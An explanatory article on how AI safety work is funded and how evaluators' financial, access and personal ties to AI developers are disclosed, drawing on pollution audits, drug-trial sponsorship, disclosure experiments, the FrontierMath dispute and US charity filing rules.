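# Disclosure of AI Safety Funding and Evaluator Relationships

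## Who pays for AI safety work, and what is there to disclose?

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The work includes research and testing. Testers give a model questions, tasks or staged situations and study its responses to learn, for instance, whether it could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. The companies that train the most capable models (developers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do much of this testing themselves, and outside organisations do some of it. The outside organisations' results appear in their own reports or in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model, its tests and its safeguards. Disclosure of funding and evaluator relationships means publishing who pays for AI safety work, what other connections the parties have, and under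 what conditions the outside organisations did their testing.

Outside testing gained political weight in September 2026, when executives of six AI companies signed a White House document voluntarily pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An evaluator's independence depends partly on its funding and ties, which the public learns about mainly from what the parties choose to publish.

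### The four kinds of actor

Philanthropic funders of safety work are foundations, pooled funds and wealthy individuals. Developers pay for their own testing and sometimes for other people's research. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. Some are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce and SecureBio. Others are businesses, such as Goodfire, which has outside investors, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI or fund research on its safety. They include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US centre CAISSI, which was called CAISI until 2026.

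Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluator organisations worldwide. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping of the field, traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations in-house, and outside evaluators ran the remaining 166 or so. The same outside evaluators worked with multiple developers and drew their money from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. In some cases, the funders included the developer being tested. The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may well miss some ties.

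The four labels describe roles, and a single body can hold several of them. The clearest example is UK AISI, which runs its own evaluations of frontier models, including tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. METR, which does similar testing, lists AISI among its funders. AISI also belongs to an international network of safety institutes that has written best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators.

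METR has several roles. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is a partner of UK AISI, and says it gives technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. Developers also combine roles. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Stanford HAI's summary of a workshop held that year, reports that OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described the company recruiting outside testers, working with safety institutes and funding outside research at the same time.

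### The kinds of tie

Funders pay for AI safety work mainly through grants and contracts. A grant supports an organisation or project without buying a particular service, while a contract fee pays for a defined piece of work. Most of METR's income is philanthropic, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Grants often pass through an intermediary that chooses the final recipients, a practice known as regranting. METR's list of supporters includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, and these entries name the fund but not the people who paid into it.

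In-kind support, meaning help other than money, can matter as much as funding. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR has written that its work with unreleased models and its free computing incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies."

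Evaluators may also receive early access to models, which they cannot buy elsewhere. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside testers early checkpoints (saved versions of a model from before release), models with fewer safeguards and, for some, a direct view of the model's written reasoning. A tester who loses that access can no longer test before release, and the developer decides who gets it next time. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the critic Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the hope of future access gives developers influence over current evaluations, and that disclosure rules do not cover this influence.

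An AI company can have a financial tie to an evaluator by owning equity in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors who would work inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements confirm the investment and the assessment but don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

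A funder can also own shares in an AI company. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares through a foundation and says he has "no personal benefit" from them. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers a critic's allegation that this stake helps fund METR through charities close to Moskovitz. Protos did not verify the allegation, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of those charities, has denied that it received the shares.

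The remaining ties come from people's jobs and personal relationships. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He therefore connects two evaluators that now both assess OpenAI. Past employment at developers is common among evaluators' staff. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Possible future employment is harder to see. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly answered "No" to the standard question about staff who simultaneously work for the developer. Bak-Coleman criticises the question because it doesn't cover job talks. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal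 relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

### When a tie is a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that gives someone a reason to favour one finding over another. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines it by the potential to compromise a researcher's judgment. *Conflicts of interest*, the guidance from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, also covers cases where other people merely see the judgment as impaired. Under both definitions, a person can have a conflict of interest without having distorted a result.

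Under METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. The test is sensible, but it relies on insiders guessing how an outsider would react, and the outsider may never see the details.

An evaluator with a conflict of interest can still criticize the company it evaluates. In November 2026, after reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) puts this disagreement in its opening summary. METR's ties to Anthropic did not stop it from contradicting the company publicly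 on that point, but readers cannot tell from the published text whether those ties softened anything else.

### Six layers of disclosure

"Disclosed" can mean very little or a great deal. It helps to split it into six layers, here from the least informative to the most:

1. **Existence:** that there is a tie at all.
2. **Identity:** who the other party is.
3. **Amount:** how much money, computing time or other help changed hands.
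4. **Terms:** what the parties agreed, such as the length of the test, the version of the model, and what any payment or renewal depends on.
5. **Control:** who could alter the report before release, by approving it, asking for changes or removing passages.
6. **Findings:** what the evaluator found, and on what evidence.

Control is strictly speaking one of the terms, but it has its own layer because it directly affects the words the reader sees. An evaluator discloses terms when it publishes the conditions of its work, as distinct from its results. Apollo Research, another evaluator, calls the right to do this "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to that right as an essential part of their arrangement.

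The layers need not be disclosed in order, and any one can be public while those next to it stay private. System cards often contain findings but little about how the testers reached them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they typically use bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

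METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions and accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

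Disclosure can also be partial. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It doesn't give the donors' names or dollar amounts. SecureBio was specific about one of its terms, reporting that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing its Astra model and that SecureBio got four. According to NPR, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Knowing the testing time helps a reader weigh SecureBio's result more than knowing a donor's name would.

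### A worked example

In a fictional example, a nonprofit called Plumbline tests a new model for a developer called Alder. Plumbline's main donor is Vera Holm, an investor who owns part of Alder's rival, Birch.

At the existence layer, Alder writes in its system card that "an external organisation" tested the model, and Plumbline mentions "philanthropic support" on its website. Readers learn that somebody outside Alder was involved and that somebody paid, but they cannot guess which way the result might be biased.

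Naming the parties changes that, though not at once. Alder names Plumbline, and Plumbline names Holm, but publishing Holm's grant does not reveal her shares in Birch. The reader has to find out about the shares elsewhere, or Plumbline has to report them. (Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 leaves this gap, since it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.) Once both the grant and the shares are known, the reader can see that Plumbline's report on Alder could be biased in either direction. The usual worry is that a tester will go easy on its client, and Plumbline does depend on Alder for access to the next model, but a harsh report would suit Holm because of her stake in Birch.

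Holm gives Plumbline $3 million a year, which is 60% of its $5 million budget. If she gave $50,000, or 1%, Plumbline could lose her grant with little effect on its budget. Holm also owns 2% of Birch, which investors value at $50 billion, so her stake is worth $1 billion. If bad news about Alder raised Birch's value by 0.5%, she would gain $5 million, more than her yearly grant. Nobody can say whether one safety report would raise the valuation that much, but the incentive is not trivial.

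Holm's grant is unrestricted, so she cannot choose which models Plumbline tests, but it comes up for renewal two months after the report. Alder paid no fee, supplied free computing time and allowed five working days for testing. Disclosing these terms lets the reader see when Plumbline is most exposed to its donor's influence, and that failing to find a dangerous ability in five days would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

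Plumbline reports that Alder saw the draft ten days before release and could remove confidential details but not change the conclusions. Alder used this right to remove the transcripts of the successful attacks. Holm saw nothing before publication.

The next layer is the findings. The model completed a hacking task in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%, and Alder had promised stronger safeguards if the rate exceeded 20%. On its own, the figure looks like a simple failure. The other five layers help a reader judge whether outside pressure influenced it. Pressure from Alder is a poor explanation because the result hurts Alder. Pressure from Holm remains possible because the result suits her and, without the missing transcripts, no one can check whether Plumbline scored the attempts too harshly. The reasonable response is to take the 30% seriously and ask an evaluator with no link to Birch to repeat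 the test. If the model had succeeded in only 2 attempts, a reader might instead suspect that the five days or Plumbline's need for future access had made the result too low.

The example is fairly plausible. Transluce, which has received donations from Anthropic employees, began a pilot at OpenAI in November 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions under which Transluce's staff will work there for six weeks.

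### Disclosing a conflict and removing it

Disclosure informs the reader but doesn't change the incentive. If Plumbline published every fact above, Holm would still own her shares and Plumbline would still need her money. Research institutions treat disclosing a conflict and managing it as separate tasks. Under ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy*, the organisation may have to report to a funder that a conflict exists and also give an assurance that it has "managed, reduced, or eliminated" the interest. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) also lists them as separate steps.

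Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees and discloses this conflict of interest by publishing the proportion. METR removes the conflict by not accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

Conflicts of interest can be reduced without banning the ties that cause them. A person with a tie can step aside from part of the work. Bak-Coleman describes how, on the American heart associations' guideline panels, a member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent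 Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. An evaluator would then depend less on any single developer, though all the contributors might still prefer lenient tests.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even distract from how much of the conflict remains. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR for reporting its staff's social ties to AI companies, then argues that those ties would probably require METR to withdraw under the rules for accountants who audit a company. That is a fair point about the standard, but it is hard to find qualified evaluators without such ties. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked in the nuclear industry and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, "and that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with those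 of the people they assess. Excluding everyone with such a past would leave few people able to do the testing. For ties of that sort, publication and partial recusal may be the most that evaluators can do for now. Bloomfield's argument does not apply to a donor's shares or a pending job offer, which an evaluator can refuse or wait out without losing expertise.

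## Does it matter who paid, and does disclosure help?

AI evaluation is too young to have much data on whether conflicts of interest change findings, or whether readers correct for the conflicts they know about. But researchers have measured the effect of payment in pollution audits and drug trials, and the effect of disclosure in laboratory experiments, medicine and company accounting.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

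Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants came under new rules, while the other half (the control group) went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

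- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool that the researchers had raised. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for real measurements. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than the estimated cost of doing the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
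- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at control plants, which showed how honestly the ordinary auditors had reported. The auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it, but the colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance.

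The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the rules had simply attracted more honest auditors. The plants under the new rules responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

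The experiment can't show which of the four parts reduced misreporting, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction. Some misreporting also continued. Under the new rules, 39% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

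The conflict of interest in Gujarat was well known. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, but knowing this did not make the auditors more honest. The regulator mostly treated the reports as a formality, so an auditor who did the job properly probably got little credit for it.

### Sponsored drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of medical research, combined 75 papers that compared studies run or funded by a drug or device company with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would too. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely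 to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and they more often did well on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. A careful reader who relied on these usual checks of method would have missed the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers suggested bias could enter, including the framing of the question, the design and analysis of the study, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Several of these have counterparts in AI testing, where a developer can decide which dangers an outsider tests for, how long the tests last and which results go into the system card.

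The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, a stronger claim than the review's grades support. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It had only four papers on harmful side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship mattered there. The studies were also observational. Companies may prefer to fund trials they expect to succeed, and their trials would then produce more favourable results even if the work was honest. That doesn't account well for conclusions that go beyond a study's own results, so at least part of the difference is probably bias.

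### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005) asked volunteers to estimate how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Each volunteer got advice from another participant who had examined the jar closely. The estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the conflict.

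On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they had no conflict, about $20 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but too little to cancel the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off. The average estimate was about $18 with disclosure and $17 without it.

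The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that they may also feel a warning makes biased advice fair. The same team found the effect again in later experiments, published in 2011 as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

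These results depend on the set-up. The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have one. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice improved. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the person being advised could punish a misleading adviser. An AI evaluator can also avoid some conflicts, for instance by turning down a donation, but it cannot avoid the conflict created by its need for access.

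### Doctors' payments and auditors' fees

Open Payments, a public US government register, applies disclosure to a whole profession. Under a 2010 law, makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, including consulting fees, meals, travel, research money and ownership stakes. Later amendments added nurse practitioners and some other clinicians. Very small gifts are exempt unless their total for the year passes a threshold. Each entry lists the company, the recipient, and the amount, date and type of payment. Recipients can dispute an entry before publication, and companies that fail to report face fines. To protect commercial secrets, companies can delay publication of some payments for research on new products until regulators approve the product or four years pass.

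The company that pays a doctor must report the payment, so the doctor can't keep it out of the register by staying quiet. By contrast, the public knows about METR's free computing mainly because METR chose to mention it.

Patients have made little use of the register. In a national survey published by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues in 2017, about 65% of respondents had recently seen a doctor who had taken industry payments, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor had taken any. A 2019 study by a team that included Pham-Kanter linked national disclosure to lower trust in doctors, including those who had received nothing. This is a drawback of disclosure, because honest people may lose credibility along with the rest.

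The register has been more useful to researchers. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched it to prescription records for about 280,000 doctors and found that those who had accepted even one company-sponsored meal prescribed the promoted brand more often. The study would have been much harder to do without the register, but it could not show that the meals caused the prescriptions, since companies may invite doctors who already like their drugs.

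A similar rule covers audit fees. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish what they paid their auditor in each of the last two years, divided into audit fees, audit-related fees, tax fees and everything else. The categories matter because an auditor that also sells consulting to a client has more to lose by upsetting that client. Researchers soon used the figures to look for bias, with mixed results. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) linked a high share of non-audit fees to signs that companies had managed their reported earnings. Mark DeFond and colleagues (2002) found no link between non-audit fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail.

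Disclosing its auditor's fees did not prevent the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001. In a filing that spring, Enron reported paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Investors could see the conflict months before the company went bankrupt. Congress later restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

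### FrontierMath

AI evaluation has had its own disclosure dispute, over a test called FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the test from very difficult, mostly unpublished maths problems with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had both the questions and the solutions, except for a set that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

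Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but the announcement didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch got permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25%. That day Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers now knew who the sponsor was, but not that it owned the problems and had most of the answers.

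The rest came out in January 2025, after the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email the problems or put them in online editors, but many did not know that an AI company was paying. Some had heard that an AI lab was involved, but not which one. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied beneath the post that Epoch had "made a mistake". He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing that OpenAI was the funder or had access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

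The contract prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI to contributors, but Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell them an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore doesn't explain why many of them didn't know there was a sponsor at all, and Epoch accepted that its communication had been at fault.

Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Several commenters wanted this in writing. Others pointed out that even without training on a private test, a developer can benefit by running many experimental models on it and keeping the changes that raise the score.

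There was also confusion about the problems Epoch was holding back. Besiroglu described them as a set OpenAI had not seen, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25%. Epoch's formal statement clarified that there would be 50 such problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper test needs problems nobody at OpenAI has seen in advance. His objection was reasonable because a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them, although there is no public evidence that OpenAI did so.

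#### Was the score wrong?

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch's own tests, published on 18 April 2025, gave o3 a score of around 10%, lower than OpenAI had claimed. The gap may have innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing time, and that the two organisations used different sets of problems (180 for OpenAI, 290 for Epoch). The model had also changed. According to a report on BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, described the public version as "a different model" and said that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

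No published test has shown that the 25% was false, and no outsider appears to have reproduced it. Later results give some reason to doubt that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers 48 harder problems. OpenAI had 28 of them with solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). If this access had given OpenAI an unfair advantage, one would expect the opposite pattern. But eight solved problems are far too few to rule out a small advantage, and a result for GPT-5 Pro doesn't settle what happened with o3.

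#### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its benchmark pages now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also disclosed more when it tested xAI's Grok 4. It reported that xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, that Epoch had signed no confidentiality agreement, and that Epoch publishes every result, but it did not give the amount. Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest problems, with technical errors on eight of the 48, so xAI's payment did not lead to a flattering score.

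Errors in the benchmark's problems were a more serious flaw, with no apparent connection to OpenAI's money. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set. An Epoch AI notice from the month before had described the review as AI-assisted. Fully disclosing the funding in 2024 would not have revealed those errors. Outsiders would have needed to check the problems themselves, which is difficult because the problems are kept secret to prevent leaks.

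### A pooled fund

If disclosure leaves the incentive in place, another option is to change who pays. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide which evaluators qualify, choose one for each assessment and pay it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

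The proposal resembles the Gujarat scheme, but it leaves out or weakens several parts.

| Gujarat experiment | Proposed fund |
|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | The fund chooses, and evaluators rotate after a set period |
| Flat fee from money the researchers had raised | Fee from money the developers contribute |
| Repeat measurements for 20% of readings | A second person reviews the work, with no set share of repeat tests |
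| Higher pay for greater accuracy | No equivalent |
| Plants had to accept the auditor | Evaluators should get sufficient access, but the plan names no authority that could compel it |

The strongest part of the plan is that developers would no longer choose their evaluators. Duflo and colleagues argue that central payment would probably fail without this, because plants would still look for a lenient auditor. Random selection would be safer than leaving the choice to the fund's managers, whose budget comes from the companies under assessment. It would also be feasible to some extent, since Gujarat's experiment drew on only about 40 audit firms and AI has a few dozen evaluators. But those evaluators specialise, and very few might be able to test for biological weapons.

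Repeat testing is the most important omission. In Gujarat, the colleges' visits gave auditors a reason to measure properly even after their fee was secure. There is tentative evidence that the visits had an effect of their own. At control plants, audit firms reported more accurately after a recent backcheck on one of their clients. A fund could use part of its budget to pay a different evaluator to repeat a random share of tests. That would be expensive if each test takes the 20 working days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary.

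The fund would also be less useful for evaluators such as METR, which already refuse company money but depend on developers for access. A pooled fee doesn't remove that dependence unless the companies also agree to give access to whichever evaluator the fund sends.

### How far the evidence carries over

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. Pollution has a true level that a second team can measure with the same equipment a few days later, whereas a model's score depends heavily on the software around it, the computing time and the exact version. The o3 case showed how two testers could get very different numbers without either having lied. Repeat tests in AI would catch a biased evaluator only if both teams used the same saved version of the model under the same conditions.

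The direction of bias is also harder to predict in AI testing than in pollution or drug testing. A factory owner always wants a low pollution reading, and a drug company wants its drug to look effective. An AI developer wants a high score on a maths test, which helps to sell the model, but usually a low score on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon. So evidence that a company reports one kind of score honestly is little reason to believe it reports the other kind honestly.

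The closest AI equivalent to the drug-trial comparison concerns scores that help sales. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight developers' models with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found no statistically significant differences. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves, and six of those were higher than Epoch's. The average gap across the seven was about one percentage point. That pattern could easily be due to chance, and the comparison was too imprecise to detect a small bias, but it suggests that large exaggerations are rare on a test that outsiders can rerun. No similar comparison is possible for most dangerous-capability tests before release, because every tester needs the developer's permission and so there is no independent group.

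The findings of the disclosure experiments probably apply only in part to AI evaluation. An evaluator that has declared its ties might feel freer to be lenient, as the advisers in the coin experiment apparently did. But the social pressure that Sah and her colleagues found came from dealing with an adviser in person, and people who read a system card rarely deal with its authors that way. The main readers of evaluation reports are governments, journalists, rival companies and other researchers, who are more like the researchers who used Open Payments than the patients who ignored it. They can compare reports from several evaluators and look for patterns if the disclosures are detailed and consistent enough.

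## What do private funders and AI developers publish about their grants?

Much of the private money for AI safety passes through American charities, which file annual returns with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Anyone can inspect most of what they file. Some funders publish much more than the returns require, while other donors use legal structures that let them publish almost nothing.

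### The legal minimum in the United States

US tax law divides charities into private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, and public charities, which draw on a wider range of donors.

A private foundation reports its grants publicly on Form 990-PF. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* require it to list every grant it paid during the year and every grant it approved but hasn't yet paid, and to give each a purpose more specific than "charitable" or "scientific". The foundation's donors are also public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

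A public charity reports its grants in schedules attached to its Form 990. Schedule I covers grants within the United States. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), the charity lists the name, address, tax number, amount and purpose for each organisation that received more than $5,000 in the year. The stated purpose may be uninformative, since the IRS accepts "general support". For grants to individuals, the charity reports only the type of help, the number of recipients and the total amount.

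Charities report grants abroad on Schedule F, which is much less informative. The form has columns for the recipient's name and tax number, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) tell charities to leave both blank. The public sees the amount, the purpose and a region such as "Europe (Including Iceland and Greenland)". The draft of the IRS's *2008 Schedule F (Form 990) Instructions* (2008) already left out the names. Charities also omit the names of individuals who receive grants abroad, to protect their confidentiality, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*.

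A US charity could thus make a large grant to a British evaluator without naming the evaluator anywhere in these schedules. Some American recipients also go unnamed, because if a charity pays an American group to pass money to a particular foreign organisation, the payment belongs on Schedule F.

Schedule B lists large donors, usually those who gave $5,000 or more. A public charity gives their names to the IRS, but under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) it can leave the names, though not the amounts, out of the public copy. A charity that passes a test of broad public support lists only donors who gave more than the greater of $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions. A $300,000 gift would therefore appear if the charity raised $10 million (a $200,000 threshold) but not if it raised $20 million (a $400,000 threshold).

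Donors who want more privacy can use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where to send it. The charity lists the grants under its own name and doesn't have to say whose account each one came from. These accounts may soon matter more for AI safety. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025) expects a lot of new money from OpenAI and Anthropic employees as they become able to sell shares, some of it through donor-advised funds.

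A wealthy donor can also give through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC set up as an ordinary business has no charitable tax exemption and files no Form 990, so the owner does not have to publish its gifts.

The remaining option is a 501(c)(4) group, a type of nonprofit that can do more political work than a charity. Since 2020, these groups have not had to give the IRS their donors' names, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). They must keep the names on file in case of an IRS examination. Their public returns show the size of each large gift, with "N/A" where the name would be.

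#### One grant by six routes

Suppose a fictional investor, Ines Marlow, wants to get $300,000 to Lantern, a small nonprofit that tests AI models. Lantern is a US organization in every row except the third.

| Route | What the public sees of the grant | What the public sees of Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Her private foundation | Lantern's name, $300,000 and the purpose | Her name as a donor to the foundation |
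| A public charity she supports | Lantern's name, $300,000 and the purpose | The size of her gift to the charity, if it is large enough to list, but not her name |
| The same charity, with Lantern based in London | "Europe", $300,000 and the purpose | The same as in the row above |
| A donor-advised fund | Lantern's name, $300,000 and the purpose, under the name of the charity that holds the account | Nothing that links her to the grant |
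| An LLC | Nothing from the company; Lantern's own return may show an unnamed gift of $300,000 | Nothing |
| A 501(c)(4) group | Lantern's name, $300,000 and the purpose | The size of her gift to the group, marked "N/A" |

Disclosure may be delayed in every row. A charity that follows the calendar year can get an extension and file its 2026 return in November 2027, so a grant paid in January 2026 could go undisclosed for 22 months. The return would cover at most the first three layers of disclosure (existence, identity and amount).

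### Coefficient Giving's database

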